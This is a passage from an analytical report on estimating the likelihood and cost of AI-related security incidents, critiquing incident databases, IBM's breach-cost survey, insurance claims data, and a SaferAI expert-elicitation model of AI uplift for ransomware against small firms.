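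Classifiers add errors of their own, which matter most for rare categories. Suppose 100 of the 6,639 records really concern prompt injection. A classifier that correctly flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other records will flag about 200 in total, twice the true number. Most of the flagged records would be about something else.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

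- **Logs of attempts.** If defences explain the low count, a random sample of companies should find many attempts and few successes. If experts overrate the danger, there should be few serious attempts in the first place.
- **Decoys.** Researchers could put unprotected assistants online, with fake customer records behind them, and count how often real attackers try to steal the records. No filter would be there to hide the danger.
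- **Audits of past activity.** Investigators could search old logs for successful injections that nobody noticed. If they found many, the voters would be right about the danger, but good defences would not be the reason for the low count.
- **Losses at poorly defended companies.** An insurer could compare claims from customers with strong and weak defences. If the weakly defended ones also lost very little, that would count against the voters, provided those companies were able to notice an attack.

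### What the collections contain

OWASP calls all its records incidents, but an entry in a vulnerability database may describe a weakness that attackers have never used. A harm database can include cases with no attacker, such as misinformation from a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy. Such cases could help explain why misinformation is so common in the records but ranked so low in a vote by security practitioners.

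The public collection *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses the term "incident" broadly. In June 2026 it had 7,725 entries, described as both real-world and research incidents. Its rules allow vulnerability disclosures and laboratory demonstrations as well as real breaches. It also includes one entry for each type of test in two programs that test models for weaknesses, so ten new types of test can add ten entries even if no attack has occurred. Analysts can filter the entries by category and by how thoroughly someone has checked them, but the total alone doesn't show these differences.

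Many records also mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, which covers an OWASP incident report, describes a breach of Mexican government agencies. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of the work and exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. The case matters to any organisation that criminals might target, but it doesn't help estimate how often outsiders will manipulate the retailer's assistant.

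Relevant records are hard to find because standard security advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved. Collectors have to search for likely words instead. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses 56 keywords to search the databases of software flaws. This search will miss any flaw whose description contains none of them, and adding a keyword can bring in years of old flaws in one day.

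Incident collections that rely on the press depend on what editors find interesting. News outlets may cover the first chatbot to sell a car for a dollar, but probably not the fiftieth. A few volunteers can also have a large influence on the count. One person has compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, so the count could fall sharply if that person took a year off.

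Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* merges two entries if they share a vulnerability number, a source number or a web link, or if their titles are similar and their dates are within a year of each other. Two news stories about one attack could therefore remain separate entries if their headlines and links differ, and two separate attacks with similar headlines could be merged. A merged entry keeps the highest severity rating from the entries it combines, so a widely reported attack has more chances to get a high rating.

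Reports also arrive late, so the most recent year in a collection is usually incomplete. A chart can show an apparent fall in attacks that disappears once the missing reports come in.

Even a complete record of incidents would not be enough to estimate likelihood, because that also requires the number of systems at risk, and incident databases record only the companies that were attacked. Twelve attacks a year on customer chatbots would mean a yearly frequency of 0.12% if 10,000 companies had such a chatbot, and 0.012% if 100,000 did.

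### Why twice as many reports need not mean twice the risk

The number of reports in a year equals the number of companies with the system, times the number of attacks per company, times the share of attacks that someone reports. Suppose a database has 10 reports in one year and 20 in the next. Each of the last four rows of this table would give 20.

| | Companies | Attacks per 100 companies | Attacks | Share reported | Reports |
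|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 4 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Attacks become more frequent | 1,000 | 8 | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| More companies adopt the system | 2,000 | 4 | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Companies report more | 1,000 | 4 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| More adoption, more reporting and better defences | 2,500 | 2 | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The risk to each company doubles only if attacks become more frequent. It stays the same if more companies adopt the system or report attacks, and in the last row it halves. A regulator might read the table differently, because doubling adoption doubles the total number of attacks that the police and courts have to deal with.

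A new EU rule should increase reports to the authorities even if attackers' behaviour does not change. Constantin describes the rule, which is part of the Cyber Resilience Act and took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers now have 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

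The rise would also be uneven, because the Act covers products and not the way a company sets up an agent. The rule would apply to a flaw in a commercial assistant, but not to a retailer's decision to give that assistant access to every customer record. If reports under the Act later fed into a ranking like OWASP's, product flaws could move up and excessive agency could move down even if the attacks had not changed.

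### The AI Security Likelihood Project

The AI Security Likelihood Project has tried to measure likelihood directly. Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security Labs leads it with the researcher Tania Sadhani, and the Foresight Institute has provided $50,000. MINT, a research group that advises the project, describes it in *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, which argues that researchers have studied the severity of AI security risks far more than their likelihood. The team planned to borrow risk-assessment methods from cyber security and to publish an open database of AI incidents with an analysis of how likely they are.

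MINT's description gives no likelihoods or other findings. Its examples, such as an attack that stops a Tesla from recognising a stop sign, are attacks that could happen, so they don't help with estimating frequency. It also cites a survey in which more than 90% of company leaders said their business used some kind of AI. This is closer to what the project would need, and similar figures for each kind of system could provide the missing number of companies at risk. "Some kind of AI" is too broad because it groups a spam filter with an assistant that has access to customer accounts.

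### A forecast of incident totals

Other researchers have forecast the number of recorded incidents instead of estimating likelihood. In January 2026, a team from an AI forecasting hackathon published a model trained on AI Incident Database records from the 1990s to 2025. The team counted any real event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so the totals include accidents as well as attacks. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024.

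The team first corrected for late reports. If 70% of a year's reports had usually arrived by a certain date, for example, 210 reports by that date would imply a full-year total of 300. It then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts in which the expected number can grow by a constant factor each year. Because reports had risen faster since about 2021, the team let the growth rate change at that point. In its simplest form, such a model for year t is

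log(expected incidents) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The team estimated a, b and c from the data. Before 2021 the last term is zero, so the expected count grows by a factor of e^b a year. After that, it grows by a factor of e^(b + c) a year. The team gave recent years more weight and used a second model to divide the total among seven types of risk.

The result was a 6- to 11-fold increase within five years, or 43% to 62% a year. The team expected malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety to grow fastest. Malicious misuse is the closest of these to attacks carried out with AI, and none of the three corresponds to attacks on AI systems.

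A simple Poisson model would give ranges that are much too narrow because it does not account for clustering in attacks. With an expected count of 233, it puts about 95% of years between 203 and 263. Press reports cluster too, since one famous case prompts reporters to look for others. The team widened its ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, varying the model's assumptions slightly from run to run, and took a 90% interval from the results. The interval is valid only if future patterns resemble past ones.

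To test the method, the team forecast the totals for 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years, then compared the forecasts with a simple extension of the recent average. The model wasn't more accurate every year, but it was much more accurate in 2024, when reports surged, which is some evidence that it can follow rapid growth. Three years are too few to test a 90% interval, though. Intervals that were right only 70% of the time would still have a 34% chance of containing all three totals, if the years were independent. The team also used the errors from this test to adjust its intervals, so the same three years can't show whether the adjusted intervals are accurate.

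The forecast depends most on the assumption that the number of incidents will keep growing. The team acknowledged that growth should level off once most organisations have adopted AI, and that its model doesn't account for new laws. A law that reduced harm could bring the true number of incidents below the forecast, while its reporting rules raised the recorded number above it. The model can't separate these effects because the yearly counts it is based on reflect both how much harm occurs and how much is reported.

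## The IBM breach-cost survey as a reference figure for impact

Incident counts don't show what each incident cost, so analysts estimating impact often use a reference figure, a published number that serves as a starting point or a check. Probably the best known is the average cost of a breach in IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which was $4.99 million in the July 2026 edition.

The IBM survey's figure is an average for a particular group of breaches. If a mid-sized retailer enters it in a risk register as the usual cost of a leak, the estimate could be fifty times too high.

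### How IBM and Ponemon make the figure

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the interviews, and IBM pays for the study, analyses the results and publishes them. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) describes the method in detail. For that edition, Ponemon recruited 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It held 3,470 interviews, nearly six per organisation, with people who knew about the breach and its costs, such as chief executives, finance heads and security staff.

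A data breach in this study is any event that may have put confidential records at risk, with or without an attacker. Human error caused 26% of the breaches and IT failures caused 23%.

Interviewees estimate each cost by marking it on a number line rather than supplying invoices. They estimate indirect costs and lost opportunities separately. Ponemon groups the costs into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Average, 2025 edition |
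|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigation, audits, crisis management | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Letters to customers, dealings with regulators | $0.39 million |
| Total | | $4.44 million |

Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches. Those in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The theft of a database with five million customers would therefore be too large to include. The retailer's false refunds would not qualify either, because they expose no records.

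### The results for July 2026

The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million. In these breaches the attacker used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation or malware. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 21% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted their own AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier.

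A second figure of about $6 million is for model inversion, an attack that recovers private training data by studying a model's outputs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection. These losses come from attacks on AI systems, whereas the first $6 million figure is for attacks carried out with AI.

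The overall average cost of a data breach in the new survey is $4.99 million, 12% above the previous $4.44 million. Security Management, the magazine of the professional association ASIS International, mistakenly reported that the average had risen to $6 million from $4.99 million a year earlier, so an estimate based on the article would start 20% too high.

### A share of breached organisations is not a yearly chance

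A manager who reads that 21% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI might conclude that the company has about a one-in-five chance of such a breach this year. But Ponemon interviews only organisations that have already had a breach. The chance for an ordinary company is

P(breach that targets AI) = P(breach) × P(it targets AI, given a breach)

and 21% is an estimate of the second factor alone. The first has to come from somewhere else. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses public records of security incidents, puts the yearly chance of at least one significant incident at 7.3% for a typical retailer. Multiplying by 21% gives 1.5%. The insurer Coalition had a yearly claims rate of 1.54% among its policyholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), and that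 would give 0.3%. Both results are rough, since neither Cyentia's incidents nor Coalition's claims match Ponemon's definition of a breach. Even the higher one is less than a tenth of what the manager feared.

The rise from 13% to 21% is also hard to interpret. Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organisations every year, so the sample would stay the same size even if breaches worldwide doubled. As with incident reports, the share could rise simply because more companies have adopted AI.

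IBM's reported 56% increase in AI-driven attacks is also a change in a share, from 16% to about 25%. It is unclear what the 25% is a share of. The global press release refers to one in four malicious breaches, while IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) refers to more than one in four organisations. If about half of the breaches were malicious, as in 2025, the 25% represents roughly 77 organisations on the first reading and about 150 on the second.

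### Averages from a few dozen answers

The averages for particular attacks rest on far fewer answers than the average for all 602 organisations. In the 2025 edition, 13% of 600 organisations, or about 78, reported an attack on their AI. Of these, 24% reported model inversion and 17% prompt injection, or about 19 and 13 organisations. If the mix of attacks was similar in 2026, the $6.07 million average for model inversion came from around 30 organisations and the $5.89 million average for prompt injection from around 21.

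Some of the industry and regional averages also come from small samples. Healthcare has had the highest average breach cost in IBM's industry ranking for more than a decade, but it made up 2% of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations. IBM (2026) based its average for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on 34 organisations.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why small samples are especially likely to mislead in surveys of losses. A reported loss can be far too high but never below zero, so low answers do little to offset exaggerated ones. If researchers survey 1,000 people and scale the results up to a population of 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

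The IBM study produces an average per breach, not a national total, but a few answers can still dominate the average for a small group. If one organisation overstated its loss by $30 million, the average for all 602 would rise by only about $50,000. The average for a group of 30 would rise by $1 million, which is nearly the whole gap between the model inversion average and the overall average.

### Whether AI caused the extra cost

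IBM describes AI-driven attacks as "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach", which implies that the same breaches would have cost about $5 million if the attackers had not used AI. The survey can't show this because it compares different organisations.

The victims' industries could explain much of the gap. IBM reports that 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, most often financial services and energy. Breaches of all kinds averaged $6.3 million in financial services and $5.2 million in energy. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI-enabled breaches were at financial firms, 12% at energy companies and the rest at organisations with average costs. The AI-enabled breaches would then average $5.67 million even if AI had added nothing to their cost, and the victims' industries would account for about $0.7 million of the $1 million gap.

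IBM's $1 million is the difference between the average cost of AI-enabled breaches and the average for all breaches, including accidents. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, describes it instead as the difference between AI-driven and "traditional malicious attacks". Accidental breaches cost less. In the 2025 edition, breaches that began with a system error or an insider's mistake averaged about $3.6 million, against $4.8 million for phishing. The gap between AI-enabled breaches and other malicious ones is therefore probably smaller than $1 million.

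Differences in how thoroughly companies investigate could bias the figures in the same direction. A company that pays for a long forensic inquiry is more likely to find signs of AI, and the inquiry also raises the cost of the breach.

IBM says this is because AI makes attacks faster and leaves defenders less time to contain them. That may well be true, and attackers' tools improved a great deal between the two editions. But in the 2025 edition, AI-enabled breaches averaged $4.49 million, only $50,000 above the overall average. The gap's growth from $50,000 to $1 million in a year could reflect better tools, a different mix of victims or a few companies reporting very large costs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare AI-enabled breaches with other malicious breaches at companies of similar size in the same industry and country. IBM's published analysis looked at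 each factor that raises or lowers costs in isolation.

IBM's 2025 figures for the added cost of shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, depend heavily on the comparison group, so an analyst who quotes one should also state the group. The added cost was $670,000 when IBM compared organisations that had a lot of shadow AI with those that had little or none, and $200,000 when it compared breaches involving shadow AI with the global average.

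### Why the mean describes so few breaches

Even a perfectly measured mean can mislead when losses have a heavy tail. Here is an invented example. Suppose losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The median is $0.5 million, and 5% of losses exceed $20 million. The spread of the logarithms, σ, is then

σ = ln(20 / 0.5) / 1.645 = 2.24

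and the mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = $0.5 million × 12.4 ≈ $6.2 million

The mean is twelve times the median and higher than about 87% of losses, so it doesn't represent a typical loss. It also understates how bad a severe loss can be, since one loss in twenty is more than three times the mean and one in a hundred exceeds $90 million. The costliest 5% of events account for 72% of total losses.

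The average of a small sample is unreliable when losses are distributed this way. A sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none of the largest 5% of losses, and its average would then typically be near $1.8 million instead of $6.2 million. Another sample of 30 might include a $90 million loss, which alone would add $3 million to the average.

The mean is still the right figure for expected yearly loss. In this example, an analyst who used the median would underestimate that loss by a factor of twelve. The median is the right figure for describing a typical event, and a high percentile is the right one for deciding how much insurance to buy.

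Real losses can be more uneven than this example. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), an edition on extreme events, examined 103 of the largest losses from 2015 to 2019. The losses totaled $18 billion, with a median of $47 million. One campaign, the NotPetya worm, accounted for nearly a fifth of that total.

### What insurers and public records show

Insurers see many incidents that never make the news. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, the median loss was $83,000, one in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million. A loss the size of IBM's average would therefore be in the top few per cent.

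Verizon disclosed only that the mean has seven figures. It withheld the exact number partly to keep language models from spreading it on social media. A lognormal distribution with Verizon's median and 97.5th percentile would have a mean of only about $740,000, so the actual distribution must have a heavier tail.

Company size makes a large difference to cost. Verizon's median was $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million, $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 above that. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) analysed 10,402 claims and divided companies at $2 billion in revenue. The larger companies made 2% of the claims but bore 51% of the cost. One claim of more than $500 million accounted for at least a fifth of that group's total cost.

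Public records, by contrast, seldom include small losses. Cyentia, which uses breach disclosures, company filings and lawsuits, reports a median loss of almost $3 million. Sasha Romanosky, an economist at the research organisation RAND, used an earlier version of the same commercial database in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016). For data breaches, he found a mean of nearly $6 million but a median of only $170,000. His mean is similar to IBM's, so comparing only the means would hide how small the typical loss in his data was.

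The table compares these figures. The counts of claims reaching $5 million come from slides for the same insurance study, NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025).

| Source | Sample | Central figure | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 organisations, medium-sized breaches | Mean $4.99 million | Largest breaches left out |
| Verizon | US claims with a recorded loss | Median $83,000 | 2.5% above $5 million |
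| NetDiligence, revenue under $2 billion | 8,936 claims | Mean $264,000 | 0.7% reach $5 million |
| NetDiligence, revenue of $2 billion or more | 235 claims | Mean $10.3 million | 24% reach $5 million |
| Coalition, in Risk & Insurance | Claims from a pool of over 100,000 policyholders | Mean $116,000 | Not given |
| Cyentia Institute | Publicly reported incidents | Median almost $3 million | Extreme losses around $32 million |
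| Romanosky | Publicly reported data breaches | Median $170,000, mean nearly $6 million | Included in the mean |

These figures can all be correct and still differ this much. A fraudulent invoice that costs a small firm $40,000 can lead to an insurance claim, but it isn't the kind of data breach Ponemon studies, and no newspaper will report it. Verizon calls its figures floors because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation, and because some claims stop at the policy's limit. But it also left out claims on which the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside, which raises the median.

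### The case for IBM's method

IBM has reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Leaving out the largest breaches makes the average more stable and so easier to plan around. IBM's average stayed between $3.86 million and $4.99 million from 2018 to 2026, while NetDiligence's yearly average for large companies ranged from $3.0 million to $20.5 million within five years. The insurer Chubb's average for companies with revenue of $1 billion or more doubled in one year, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026).

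The drawback of that stability is that the figure is little help in estimating the cost of a disaster. IBM warns against multiplying its cost per record to estimate the cost of breaches involving millions of records. Multiplying the 2025 figure of $160 per customer record by five million stolen records gives $800 million, an estimate the study does not support.

The IBM survey has the further advantage of covering costs that insurers mostly don't see. Lost business made up 31% of the 2025 average, and it is a real loss whether or not a policy covers it. Ponemon uses the number line because it protects confidentiality and persuades more organisations to take part. Ponemon also limited the list of costs to those that apply across many kinds of business, and it recruits organisations with similar characteristics each year, which makes editions more comparable.

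These choices make the answers more complete but not more accurate. A finance director can look up what the investigators charged, but has to guess to some extent how many customers left because of a breach. IBM acknowledges that interviewees may be inaccurate or untruthful, that organisations which declined to take part may have had different costs, and that the sample probably leans towards those with more mature security programmes. It also states that nobody can calculate margins of error from the data, because the sample isn't a scientific one. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the 12% rise in the average is larger than chance would produce.

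The survey is most useful to an organisation that resembles the ones surveyed and wants an idea of what a medium-sized breach costs, including the cost of lost customers. It is much less useful to a small company, or for estimating the cost of a catastrophe or a specific attack on an AI system.

### Anchoring on a published number

A poorly matched figure can distort an estimate even when the analyst knows it is poorly matched. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though everyone could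 see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman called it anchoring when people start from whatever number is in front of them and adjust too little. An analyst who starts from $4.99 million may cut it to $2 million for a small retailer, while a colleague who starts from Verizon's $83,000 may raise it to $200,000, and both may think they made a large adjustment.

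Unlike the random numbers from the wheel in the anchoring experiment, breach-cost figures contain information, so ignoring them would be a mistake. A sensible precaution is to write down a range before looking up any figures, then work from at least two that lie far apart. This won't remove anchoring, but the analyst will at least have to explain any large gap between the first range and the final one.

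### Adjusting a reference figure for one retailer

Suppose a US retailer with $100 million in annual revenue wants to estimate what it would cost if a prompt injection made its customer-service assistant leak personal records. The assistant can access the records of 40,000 customers. The numbers below are illustrative, and several are judgements.

The analyst begins by choosing a comparison group. IBM's $5.89 million figure is for prompt injection, the same type of attack, but it comes from perhaps 21 organisations of unknown size. Its $6 million figure for AI-enabled breaches covers attackers who use AI, whereas here the attacker targets the AI system. Most of the cost of a leak comes from what the company has to do afterwards, and that cost depends more on the company's size and the records involved than on the method of attack. US insurance claims from companies of similar size are therefore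 a better starting point. Verizon's median for that group is $96,000, and even among the costliest 2.5% of claims the loss stayed within about 2% of revenue, which would be $2 million for this retailer.

The next step is to adjust for size, sector and data. The choice of group has already dealt with size and country. IBM's averages are a weak basis for the sector adjustment, because each further adjustment leaves fewer organisations behind the number. Only about 30 of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition were retailers, and about 11% of the whole sample was American, so the study may have included three or so American retailers. Retailers averaged $3.54 million in that edition, 80% of the overall figure. Applying that 80% to the 2026 US average of $11.5 million would give $9.2 million, which is 9% of the retailer's revenue and far outside what Verizon found for companies of this size.

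Verizon's retail figures are more helpful. Business interruption made up 44% of retailers' known losses, but a leak doesn't stop sales unless the retailer has to shut down its systems. That is a reason to estimate a lower loss. There are also reasons to estimate a higher one, because many insurance claims involve no exposed records, while this event always does, and the claims omit losses from customers who leave. The analyst raises the median from $96,000 to $150,000. A lower figure would make more sense if the assistant could look up only one order at a time.

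The analyst settles on a 90% interval from $10,000 to $2.25 million, a factor of 15 on either side of that median. If losses are lognormal, the mean is about $580,000, which is the figure to multiply by the expected frequency. The mean is very sensitive to the top of the range. Doubling the upper limit to $4.5 million with the same median would more than double the mean, to about $1.3 million. Studying the worst cases is therefore more useful than refining the median.

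The analyst then checks the range against NetDiligence's claims data for smaller companies. Their average revenue is $108 million, close to the retailer's, although many are far smaller. Their mean loss was $264,000, and 0.7% of their claims reached $5 million. The analyst's range implies a mean more than twice as high and a 1.7% chance of reaching $5 million. These higher figures may be right for an event that always exposes customer records, but the analyst should either give that reason or lower the estimate. Under the analyst's range, only about one leak in sixty would exceed IBM's $4.99 million, so IBM's figure is a reasonable severe case for this retailer.

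A second source can check the first only if it uses different data. Verizon and NetDiligence both collect claims from insurers and may have some of the same ones, and Cyentia and Romanosky drew on the same database. Agreement within either pair is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between sources with separate data.

Finally, the analyst records each number's publisher, edition, currency, the period in which the breaches happened, the kind of average and the group it describes. Without the edition, whoever updates the estimate later won't know which figure to replace. The period matters because losses can change a lot over time. Cyentia's median rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million in about 15 years, so Romanosky's $170,000 may now be far too low for publicly reported breaches.

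It is safer to copy figures from IBM's report than from secondary sources. Baker Donelson gives the rise in the US average breach cost as 11% and Alston & Bird gives it as 14%, although IBM's published averages of $10.22 million and $11.5 million imply about 12.5%. IBM's own figures also need checking, because a chart in the 2025 edition is labeled as showing cost differences from an average of $4.88 million, which was the 2024 figure.

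## A ransomware model built on nine experts' estimates

Insurance claims and breach surveys record past losses, so they can't show how losses will change as criminals get more capable AI. To estimate that, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack carried out with AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, led the work.

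Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Language models simulated the experts in the other eight.

### Four factors and one multiplication

The attackers in the ransomware scenario are a group of about ten professional criminals with around $1 million in resources. They are affiliates, who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal organisation and give it a share of each ransom. Their targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in yearly revenue. The group gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies the firm's data and encrypts its files. It then demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private, which is known as double extortion.

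Yearly harm is the product of four factors:

Harm = groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this type of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
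| Ransom per success, counting victims who don't pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The model calculates the chance of success from a list of steps adapted from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attempt succeeds only if every step does.

| Step | Baseline chance | Benchmark for AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
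| Get in through the flaw | 60% | BountyBench |
| Run malicious code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | BountyBench |
| Map the network | 85% | None |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | Cybench |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | None |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | None |
| Copy the data out | 85% | None |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | Cybench |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | |

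If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, they make 2,000 attempts in total, of which 6.4%, or 128, succeed. At about $0.8 million per success, the yearly harm is about $102 million.

This is a worldwide total for one narrow type of attack. If there were a million similar firms, each would have about a 0.013% chance per year of being successfully attacked.

### Where the baseline numbers come from

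Nobody publishes a count of ransomware groups that fit this description, so Murray and colleagues started with an estimate of ransomware affiliates and narrowed it down. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, had 193 affiliates at its peak. The team assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest operators and 50 for each of five others, a total of 700. They then assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those used double extortion, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which the team rounded to ten.

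Some of these shares are very uncertain. The 40% for double extortion comes from one source, while the security company Arctic Wolf found data theft in 96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases may have involved theft without encryption. But if 90% of groups used double extortion, there would be about 21 groups instead of 10, and the total harm would double.

The team first estimated how many attacks a group could attempt in a year. An average attempt takes about five person-days, because half of them fail within a day. With six members working on attacks, a group could make six attempts a week. The team halved this to allow for coordination, which gives about 150 a year. Past cases suggested a higher figure. If each member succeeds three or four times a year and 10% of attempts succeed, a group of ten must make about 350 attempts a year. A group that wanted one paid ransom a month would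 need about 400. The team settled on 200 attempts a year.

The two higher figures assume a 10% success rate, but the probabilities of the model's steps multiply to 6.4%. Using that rate changes the figures to roughly 550 and 625, both above the model's 95th percentile of 500. The past cases are also ambiguous, because the team counted each LockBit affiliate as one person, while elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group. LockBit's roughly 190 affiliates attacked about 2,500 victims in four years, or about three a year each. If these affiliates were groups, a group would succeed about three times a year, compared with 13 in the model.

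Recovery costs make up four-fifths of the damage. The estimate for them comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, and it is probably too high for an ordinary attack because the survey asked firms about their most significant one. The team based its ransom estimate on the same survey's typical payment of $106,000. It treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median in an earlier edition, to get a mean of $550,000. It then assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack.

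The team checked the result against worldwide ransom payments. In the model, ten groups would collect about $21 million a year. Scaling that up to the roughly 3,000 people the team assumed work as affiliates gives about $600 million. The analytics company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The totals are close enough to be reassuring about the overall scale, but the check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the harm. It also can't show that each factor is right, since twice as many groups making half as many attempts would give the same total.

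A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. In their companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches errors. They altered three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer disagreed with all three altered values. One large alteration cut the chance of collecting data from 90% to 25%. Another raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors. The paper reproduces comments only on the altered values, so it is unclear whether the reviewer also objected to genuine ones.

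### How AI enters the model

To estimate uplift, the team asked experts to suppose that a criminal group has full access to an AI, and that a particular test task is the hardest one the AI can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimated the group's chance of getting through a given step. They assumed that the AI could also solve every easier task but would usually fail at harder ones, and they considered what else such an AI could probably do.

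The tasks come from two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench contains about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the modelling team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

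Each factor depends on only one benchmark. BountyBench is a natural match for breaking in because its tasks involve attacking real software, but other matches are weaker. The team linked ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, but acknowledges that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

Experts give estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which show how they expect each factor to change as AI ability increases. When developers release a new AI, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and use the estimates for that task without consulting the experts again.

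AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so finding the "hardest task" requires an approximation. In the best BountyBench result that the team knew of, OpenAI's o3 solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated o3 as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks.

The human panel had not judged the 14th task, so the team used one called librechat instead. The team ranks librechat 13th in its explanation but 16th in its list of panel tasks. If 16th is correct, the team would have chosen a much easier task, ranked 3rd, by following its own rule, and its estimate of the risk in 2025 would probably have been lower.

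### What the panel did

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a type of Delphi study. Experts estimate separately, discuss one another's reasons and then estimate again. They don't have to agree or change their answers.

For each estimate, experts gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the true value. The protocol uses these four questions to reduce overconfidence. An expert who can't give a range with 90% confidence may give a narrower one with 60% confidence.

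Every expert had to make 50 estimates in each round, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, and give written reasons. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting) led an online discussion. The process took weeks or months of part-time work, which may help explain why 34 of the 43 didn't take part. The team calls the nine a convenience sample, and there is no evidence that they represent the field.

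To save effort, the team didn't ask the panel about steps with a baseline success rate of at least 85%, because it reasoned that AI could add little to them. AI could add little to any one of these steps, but there are four, and an attacker gets through all of them only 58.5% of the time. An AI that made all four certain to succeed would raise the overall success rate by 71%, and the panel's estimates leave out any such gain.

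### What the experts argued about

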